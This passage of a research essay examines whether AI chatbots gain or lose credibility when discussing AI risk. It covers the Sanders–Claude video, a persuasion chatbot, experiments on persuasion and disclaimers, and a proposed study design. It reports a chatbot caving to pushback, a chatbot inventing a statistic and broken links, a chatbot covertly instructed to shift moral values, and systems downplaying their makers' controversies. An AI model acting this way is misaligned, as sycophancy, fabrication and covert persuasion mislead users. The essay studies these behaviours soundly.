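Some people were impressed. The security expert Bruce Schneier shared the video, commenting only that Claude was "actually pretty good on the issues" (Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy*). On a privacy forum, a user who posted *Sen. Bernie Sanders has chilling conversation about privacy* hoped it would change minds.

Schneier's readers were less convinced. One asked what Claude would have told an equally prominent politician from the other side. Aiello found Reddit users complaining that Sanders had pressed the chatbot until it agreed with him, and others asking why he had used Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model, instead of the more powerful Opus. Another user disagreed with Sanders about the moratorium but defended him, saying that he had only pushed back and that it wasn't his fault Claude gave in.

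The conservative news site RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026) accused Sanders of treating generated text as something close to sworn testimony. It accepted that data collection raises real concerns, but said that Claude's agreement doesn't make them any truer. Some of the mockery came from the left. The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI, privacy* quotes the left-wing journalist Taylor Lorenz, who was reminded of a joke about typing "I'm evil" into a document and getting scared. So whether people believed the chatbot depended on their beliefs about chatbots as well as their opinion of Sanders.

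A few people reacted less predictably. Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *Bernie Sanders, "I spoke to AI agent Claude"* (2026), a post on a university course site, describes Claude's answers as thorough and seemingly honest, but says that Sanders appeared able to steer them towards his own views. In November, the blogger Peter Sinclair shared a video of Sanders questioning Claude and admitted he had never asked ChatGPT anything so probing, perhaps for fear of embarrassing or angering it (*Bernie Sanders Quizzes Claude on AI, Privacy, and Security*, 2026). This was partly a joke, but it closely resembles the politeness towards computers that Nass found in the 1990s.

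Much of the published criticism was about how chatbots behave rather than whether companies collect too much data. Lee's theory offers a possible reason. A chatbot that abandons its advice after one objection surprises people, and this kind of surprise makes them think about the source. If the chatbot had not reversed itself, more viewers might have argued about privacy.

These reactions show how widely people can differ over the same nine-minute video, but not how many viewers held each opinion or whether the video changed the public's average view of data centres. People who post comments tend to feel more strongly than people who don't, and a view count includes viewers who left early or watched twice. To measure an average effect, researchers would have to show the video to randomly chosen people and ask their views before and after. Another group would need to watch Sanders make the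 same points without Claude, because many people might find him just as persuasive alone.

### Chatbots built to argue that AI is dangerous

Campaigners can build a chatbot to make their case instead of interviewing a company's chatbot. The appeal is that a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive on British political issues in conversation than through a fixed message.

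Mikhail Samin, who runs a nonprofit called the AI Safety and Governance Fund, announced such a chatbot in October 2025. It is for people who don't believe that AI will kill everyone. They type in a question or counterargument, and the chatbot explains why they should worry. According to Samin's project page on Manifund, a funding site, the chatbot works from 290,000 tokens of material on AI safety, or very roughly 200,000 words. Samin estimates that about a third of its replies are basically perfect (Samin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*).

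After a reply, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). When Samin announced the project, the 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. On its website, the AI Safety and Governance Fund concludes from these ratings that users moved, on average, nearly halfway towards completely changing their minds.

The ratings don't support that claim. The question is about helpfulness, but the top of the scale is about changing one's mind. Someone who found a reply fairly clear and still disagreed with it might choose 5. Low scores are ambiguous too. One person who gave 0 explained that they had already been convinced, and leaving them out raises the average to 4.65. A proper measure would be to ask people the same question before and after the conversation, such as how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction.

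The sample is also very small. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the 95% interval around the average would run from about 3.0 to 5.9.

Samin was most concerned about self-selection, because people who rate a reply may differ from people who don't. The 24 ratings add up to 107 points. If a hypothetical 76 more people had used the chatbot, remained completely unconvinced and left without rating it, the average for all 100 would be 1.07 instead of 4.46.

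People also select themselves before they reach the chatbot. The fund reports that about 5% of the general public who see its best adverts click on them, which is a high rate for online advertising. Ratings from people who came through adverts had the same median as the rest and a noticeably higher average. The overall average fell after Samin posted about the chatbot on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already take AI risk seriously. AIGSI × AISGF, a later version of the fund's website, reports advert users separately and describes them as more representative. They are probably more representative than forum readers, but they are still the small share of people who chose to click.

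A forum user called titotal asked the chatbot about expert opinion. It gave a figure of 69% and a quotation, neither of which was in the paper it cited, and its links did not work. Titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the website warns users about invented links, and that in the same conversation the chatbot had said surveys don't show an overwhelming majority of researchers expecting extinction. Samin added that most users discuss the arguments and rarely ask for such figures.

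Another forum user, Ian Turner, asked whether the same method could convince people of something false, such as that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the chatbot worked because its arguments were valid, but kept its instructions private out of worry that someone could alter them to argue for anything. Turner's concern is reasonable, because accuracy was hardly related to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Changing many minds about AI risk would therefore not show that a chatbot's arguments were sound.

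AISafety.info, a website run by specialists and volunteers, has a chatbot that makes invented sources easier to catch. The site's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the chatbot searches a chosen collection of AI safety writing for relevant passages, has a language model summarise them, and shows the summary with links. The chatbot can still make things up, but users can compare the summary with the originals. Checking the originals protects users less against a one-sided collection than against a false summary, and the collection may be one-sided because people who write about AI safety are more likely than others to think the danger is real. No published study seems to have measured whether this chatbot changes anyone's views.

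The closest thing to a controlled test is *DeliberationBench* (2026), a randomised experiment with six AI models and twelve policy topics, half of them about how people and chatbots interact. Participants gave their views on some proposals, and those in the discussion group then discussed the topic with a chatbot. The researchers tested whether people's views changed in the same way as in deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth. The chatbots discussed the topics without campaigning, and the topics did not include extinction.

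Its control group deals with a problem that Samin's ratings can't. The researchers expected that merely talking to a chatbot might teach people something about AI and so change their views on AI policy. Similarly, someone who argues with Samin's chatbot might become more worried because a machine argued so well, whatever it said. To separate the effect of the chatbot's skill from the effect of what it said, a comparison group would have to talk to an equally capable chatbot about something else.

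Human speakers can also make a willing audience more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. Their median estimate of existential risk, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. These listeners were not typical. Even before the talk, their median was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, although the two surveys worded the question differently.

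A fair trial of Samin's chatbot would therefore recruit people who hadn't gone looking for it. Some would talk to the chatbot, some would read a human-written essay with the same arguments, and some would discuss an unrelated subject with another chatbot. The trial would show how well Samin's chatbot persuades people who have agreed to take part, but not how many others would start a conversation with it.

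## Does an AI system gain or lose credibility when the subject is AI itself?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some people get a statement about AI risk, safety or regulation from an AI system and others get the same statement from a human. Researchers have instead compared different messages on the subject. In one experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk most increased people's sense of the danger, while hopeful ones most increased support for regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that little research has examined how audiences revise their views of this risk when they hear arguments about it.

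Evidence from other topics may not apply to AI, because a chatbot that discusses AI is discussing systems like itself and its maker's business. Readers who have no particular reason to suspect a chatbot of bias about mortgage rates might well suspect it of bias about whether governments should restrict chatbots.

### Four accounts of who is speaking

Whether an AI system gains or loses credibility when it talks about AI should depend on source orientation, meaning what kind of source people think they are hearing. If they think it is an objective machine, both a warning and a reassurance would be more believable. If they think it is an interested party, with something to lose if governments restrict AI, a warning would be more believable because it goes against that interest, and a reassurance would be less believable.

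People may also attribute a chatbot's message to the company behind it. A reassurance would then sound like a sales pitch, while a warning could seem candid, or like marketing for a powerful product. Or they may attribute the message to the person who asked the question and published the answer, and discount whatever the chatbot said.

The table compares each case with the same words from a human who has no stake in the matter.

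| Who people think is speaking | Warning | Reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An objective machine | Gains | Gains |
| An interested party | Gains | Loses |
| The company | Gains as candour, loses as marketing | Loses |
| The questioner | Loses | Loses |

The likelihood ratio shows why a warning can be stronger evidence when its source has an interest in reassuring people. In an invented example, a reader starts with a 10% estimate of some danger and then gets either a warning or a reassurance.

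| | Impartial source | Source that prefers to reassure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 20% | 5% |
| Reader's estimate after a warning | 31% | 47% |
| Reader's estimate after a reassurance | 3% | 7% |

The source that prefers to reassure warns less often, but its warnings are stronger evidence because it hardly ever warns when there is no danger. Its reassurances are weaker evidence because it gives them most of the time whether or not the danger is real. Its warnings are more credible than an impartial source's only if its preference reduces false warnings proportionally more than true ones. If both were halved, so that it warned in 40% of cases with real danger and 10% of cases without, the reader's estimate of the danger after a warning would be 31%, the same as with an impartial source.

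### Whether people hear an objective machine

Most of the evidence on political and moral subjects goes against the idea that machines gain credibility by seeming objective. Wang and Huang's meta-analysis found that readers rated social and political news lower overall when it had a machine byline. In a separate experiment, people found arguments about health, finance and politics less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, even if the AI was described as an expert.

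*Artificial Influence?*, the working paper by Goel and others, tested the machine heuristic more directly. An AI tried to correct people's false or unsupported beliefs, and the researchers varied who people thought the corrections came from. Corrections attributed to an expert reduced people's certainty significantly more than those attributed to a fellow survey taker, but corrections attributed to ChatGPT did not. People who thought AI was objective and knowledgeable were not significantly more open to corrections attributed to ChatGPT, although the heuristic predicts that they would be.

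Machines can still influence people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to shift people's judgements of half the scenarios and to chat about something neutral for the other half. The targeted judgements shifted, and the effect grew over two weeks. But the experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a human persuader, so it doesn't show whether being a machine helped.

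People may also trust a chatbot for reasons unrelated to objectivity. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions and found that people trusted a chatbot more when it seemed warm, competent and able to understand their feelings. These qualities had a stronger effect on how human the chatbot seemed, and how connected people felt to it, when the topic was subjective and personal, such as relationships. Someone who asks whether AI will take their job may therefore respond more to how sympathetic a chatbot seems than to how neutral it seems.

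### Whether people think a machine has anything to lose

*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that an ordinary chatbot has no stake in most policies, because it owns no property, supports no family and loses no status when one policy wins. Recommendations about overseeing or replacing the system may be an exception, because objectives connected to its continued role could influence them.

The same work distinguishes three things people might mean by an AI's self-interest. A model may write as though it wants to survive. A system may have a practical reason to keep running, because it can't finish its task otherwise. Or it may experience its own existence as valuable. The interested-party account requires only that people believe one of the last two, even if the belief is false.

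Few people seem to believe that chatbots have feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans what ChatGPT is capable of. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants gave it an average of 59 for traits such as planning and reasoning but 12 for feelings such as fear and hope. Although 57% allowed some possibility that it was conscious, the median rating for consciousness was 6. So if people see ChatGPT as an interested party, they are more likely to think it is planning toward a goal than that it is afraid of being switched off.

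Participants also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they thought was ChatGPT's answer, and could change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants and were right only 62% of the time. People who thought ChatGPT was intelligent followed its supposed answers more often. Those who thought it had feelings followed them slightly less often, perhaps because they expected an emotional adviser to be biased or unpredictable.

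People who believed ChatGPT was conscious did not follow its advice more, although they said they trusted it more in general. A survey of trust alone would therefore have been misleading about their behaviour. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so the links may have other causes. Feelings may also matter differently for questions that are less dry than the factual ones used here, such as the population of Colombia.

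A chatbot that seemed to have feelings might also frighten people regardless of its argument. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. If a chatbot says "I am afraid of what I might become", some listeners may grow more worried because the machine appears to feel fear. An experimenter who measured only concern could mistake the rise for trust in the chatbot's judgement.

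### Whether people hear the company

Surveys of trust in AI companies can't show whether people would take a company's warning about AI as candour or marketing. People who distrust these companies could conclude that the danger must be serious if even the companies admit it, or that the companies are exaggerating it to impress investors. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) at least separates the possible sources, by asking Americans how far they trust government, companies and AI systems themselves. A more useful survey would also ask what people think a company gains or loses by warning them.

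Experiments on persuasion show that a chatbot can be much less persuasive when people suspect it has a motive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved their chatbot's effect by revealing the instructions a campaign had given it, and the disclosure's estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. A more general warning also worked in two experiments by Orchinik and Rand (2026), reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking politics with a chatbot, some of the 3,208 participants read that such systems make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". Warnings of this kind reduced the change in their attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also revealing which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

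However, knowing the chatbot's aim made little difference when the subject was a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested several versions of a debunking conversation on 2,193 Americans in total. One version told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and another presented the conversation as a debate. Neither substantially weakened the effect. It weakened substantially only when the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. About 130 people received the advance notice, so the study had a reasonable chance of detecting a halved effect, but not a small reduction.

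The notice in the conspiracy experiment said only that the AI was trying to persuade people, but Orchinik and Rand also told people that a chatbot may select its information. The conspiracy experiment also dealt with factual claims that evidence can contradict, whereas Orchinik and Rand studied political questions, which usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. They caution that their warning may work differently on factual beliefs.

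If a chatbot reports that a model cheated on a published safety test, the motives of the chatbot's maker should matter little, because anyone can look up the test. Those motives should matter more if the chatbot recommends a licensing law that its maker could easily comply with and smaller rivals could not. Readers have some reason to be suspicious, since Finke and Casper found that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies.

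People may see a chatbot's warning about AI as candour or marketing depending on what its maker would lose by following it. One warning might be that every company, including the chatbot's maker, should delay its next model. Another might be that AI is so dangerous that only careful companies like its maker should build it. Only the first would require the maker to give something up. Researchers could compare how people respond to the two warnings with and without the company's name.

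### When somebody else asked the question

No experiment seems to have varied who asked the chatbot about AI. Some critics of the Sanders video blamed the senator's questions for the chatbot's answers, which suggests that viewers think about the questioner. Their suspicion probably depends on the answer too, and should be greater when the answer suits the person who published it. If the head of an AI company posted a chatbot's warning about AI, or a campaigner against AI posted its reassurance, viewers would have less reason to suspect that the questioner had arranged the answer.

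A student who types in their own question can't attribute the chatbot's answer to someone else's wording. The questioner account therefore predicts that the student will find the answer less credible only if they suspect the chatbot is telling them what they want to hear.

Research on natural disasters also suggests that people may find a chatbot's warning more credible when a human source agrees with it. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports that people trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, but that consistent messages from both raised their trust and their intention to protect themselves. By the same reasoning, an official might gain some credibility by quoting a chatbot that agrees.

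When the two disaster warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the more serious one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. Losing a home to a flood is much worse than spending an afternoon preparing for one that never comes. This gives warnings an advantage over reassurances, whoever the speaker is. The comparison is weaker for AI, because most people can do little about it except support a policy, and nobody would survive to regret ignoring a correct forecast of extinction. Still, researchers can't test the four accounts just by seeing whether an AI's warnings persuade people more than its reassurances. They also need to know how well the same messages work from a human.

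### Disclaimers as small warnings about AI

Chatbots already carry warnings about themselves, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In experiments, these notices have mostly neither lowered nor raised people's trust in the chatbot. Trust should fall if people accept the warning, but it might rise if they treat the warning as an honest admission against the speaker's interest.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave Americans a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT's own notice, placed after the article, did not significantly affect readers' trust in AI or their reliance on the article. The evidence for no effect was moderate for reliance but weak for trust, with about 100 people in each group.

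In a German experiment in October 2023, 508 adults read a chatbot's advice on sunscreen. A notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its quality uncertain did not significantly lower their trust in the chatbot or their belief in the advice. More than half the participants failed a question about whether they had seen such a notice, but the notice had no significant effect on those who answered correctly either.

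Making people acknowledge the notice doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 669 people write political opinions and then edit an AI's version. Some had to acknowledge twice a pop-up saying, for example, that AI tends to make a writer's opinion seem more extreme. The pop-up did not reliably change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

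*But it sounded confident* found that disclaimers on a chatbot's medical advice made people somewhat more willing to seek a second opinion, though the effect depended heavily on the medical scenario. Whether the chatbot used confident or tentative language made little difference, because people generally thought it sounded confident either way. A chatbot's careful remark that experts disagree about AI risk may therefore convey less doubt than its developer intended.

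People may be right to ignore a standard notice, because it appears under both good and bad answers and so gives no information about the answer above it. These experiments are therefore poor evidence of how people would respond if a chatbot gave a specific warning in reply to a question. They do suggest that if a chatbot added a sentence about existential risk to every reply, people would soon ignore that too.

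### How a warning could weaken itself

A chatbot that warns people that AI systems can manipulate them may become less persuasive to those who believe the warning, including about that danger. Participants in Orchinik and Rand's study read much the same warning from the researchers, and it halved the influence of the conversation that followed.

Other ways of teaching people about AI may also make them harder for an AI to persuade. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a role-playing exercise in which people learned how companies train language models. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by an AI were 42% lower than a control group's. For example, if 60% of people would otherwise have agreed to a request, about 47% would agree after the exercise. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so the true reduction could be much smaller.

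Spearing and colleagues seem to have found the reverse of Orchinik and Rand's result. They told some participants, before showing them the article, that AI systems can be biased and can invent facts. This warning lowered trust in AI in both experiments but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without significantly lowering trust in AI, which fell by only 0.83 points out of 100.

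The persuasion results conflict less than they appear to. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, the article shifted people's reasoning by about 0.85 standard deviations, and the explanation about AI reduced this shift by 0.25, or roughly 30%. With about 100 people per group, the margin of error was nearly 0.3, so the true reduction could have been half of the article's effect or zero. In the first experiment, the reduction was only about 0.07. The content of the warnings may also matter, since Spearing and colleagues mostly warned that AI systems can be wrong, while Orchinik and Rand also warned that they can be dishonest.

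Distrust of an AI source may weaken its argument more once someone has responded to it. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, a correction after the article reduced the article's influence, and it worked better when people had also read the explanation about AI beforehand. If a chatbot's warning made people doubt chatbots in general, it might therefore persuade them at first but lose its influence more easily when a critic responds.

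A warning's content should also affect how much it undermines its own credibility. "Future AI systems could escape human control" implies little about whether today's chatbot can summarise an argument correctly. But if a chatbot says "Systems like me mislead people about AI", listeners have some reason for concern whether or not the statement is true. If it is true, they have a reason to distrust the chatbot, and if it is false, the chatbot has just misled them about AI. A single misleading answer is still far from being evidence of catastrophe.

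A chatbot's warning about AI could leave a person trusting the chatbot less and supporting regulation more. Researchers who measured only trust would conclude that the warning had failed. The opposite may happen with people who get useful answers from the chatbot every day. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made AI advisers, but not human advisers, more persuasive. Such users might accept the warning because the chatbot has been useful before, or keep relying on it as if it had never warned them.

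### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The simplest experiment would have four groups. Everyone would read either a warning or a reassurance about AI, and the label would attribute it to either an AI system or a human. Researchers would measure people's concern about AI on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and count movement in the direction of the message as persuasion. The main result would be the interaction, which measures whether the AI label affects the two messages differently:

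interaction = (AI warning − human warning) − (AI reassurance − human reassurance)

Suppose the warning shifts people by 8 points under the AI label and 7 under the human label, while the reassurance shifts them by 4 and 6. The interaction is (8 − 7) − (4 − 6) = 3 points. A positive interaction would fit the interested-party account. If people saw the AI as an objective machine, the AI label would help both messages, and if they blamed the questioner, it would hurt both. In either case, the interaction would be near zero.

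An interaction needs a larger sample than an ordinary difference between two labels. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. If *N* people split evenly and individual answers have a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard errors are:

difference between two labels: 2*σ* / √*N*

interaction: 4*σ* / √*N*

Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label, or 1,000 across the two groups they were comparing, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. An 80% chance requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, so their plan implies a standard error of about 1.07 points and a standard deviation of about 17 points. The interaction's standard error is twice as large for the same number of people. Halving it takes four times as many people, so an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction requires about 4,000 people, or 1,000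 in each of four groups. With only 1,000 people in total, the chance would be about 29%.

Smaller interactions require much larger samples. An interaction of 1.5 points would require 16,000 people, which is where the "16 times" in the title comes from, and one of 1 point would require 36,000. If opinions about AI are firmer than those on the policies in the Gallegos experiment, messages will shift them less, and even a 3-point interaction may be too much to expect.

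Even a study of 4,000 people could leave it unclear whether the AI label strengthened the warning, weakened the reassurance, or did both. Suppose the label adds 1.5 points to the warning's effect and takes 1.5 from the reassurance's. The study would probably detect that the label affects the two messages differently, but it would have only about a 50% chance of detecting each change separately.

Some accounts also predict the same result, so a larger sample wouldn't help researchers distinguish them. If people think they are hearing from a candid company, the warning gains credibility and the reassurance loses it, just as when they think the AI has its own interests at stake. If they take the company's warning as marketing, both messages lose credibility, just as when they attribute the answer to the questioner. Researchers would therefore have to ask participants who they thought was speaking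 and what that speaker stood to gain.

Wardle and colleagues recommend measuring people's ideas about the chatbot before and during the interaction. But asking beforehand could make people think about the source, which they otherwise seldom do, according to Lee's theory. As a compromise, researchers could ask most participants about the chatbot only after they report their concern about AI, and ask a randomly chosen minority first to see whether the question changes the result.

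The answers would still not prove what caused the persuasion, because people who think of the company may differ in other ways from people who think of a machine. Researchers could address this by assigning the labels at random. One AI label would give no further details, another would name the company, and a third would say that a campaigner had asked the question. Adding a human label would make four, and pairing each with either a warning or a reassurance would make eight groups. With 1,000 people per group, the study would need 8,000 participants, and researchers could compare any two labels as precisely as in the simpler experiment.

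An academic with no ties to AI companies would make a clearer human comparison than a safety researcher at one, who may seem to have the same interests as the company's chatbot. Each type of message should come in several versions, some with evidence and some with only a forecast, since the source label probably matters more when readers have no evidence to weigh.

The researchers could then test whether a warning about AI makes the system that gave it less persuasive by showing everyone in the AI groups a second message from the same system on an unrelated subject, such as housing. If people who read the warning were harder to persuade about housing than people who read the reassurance, the warning would have reduced the system's influence, even if their answers to a general question about trust had not changed.
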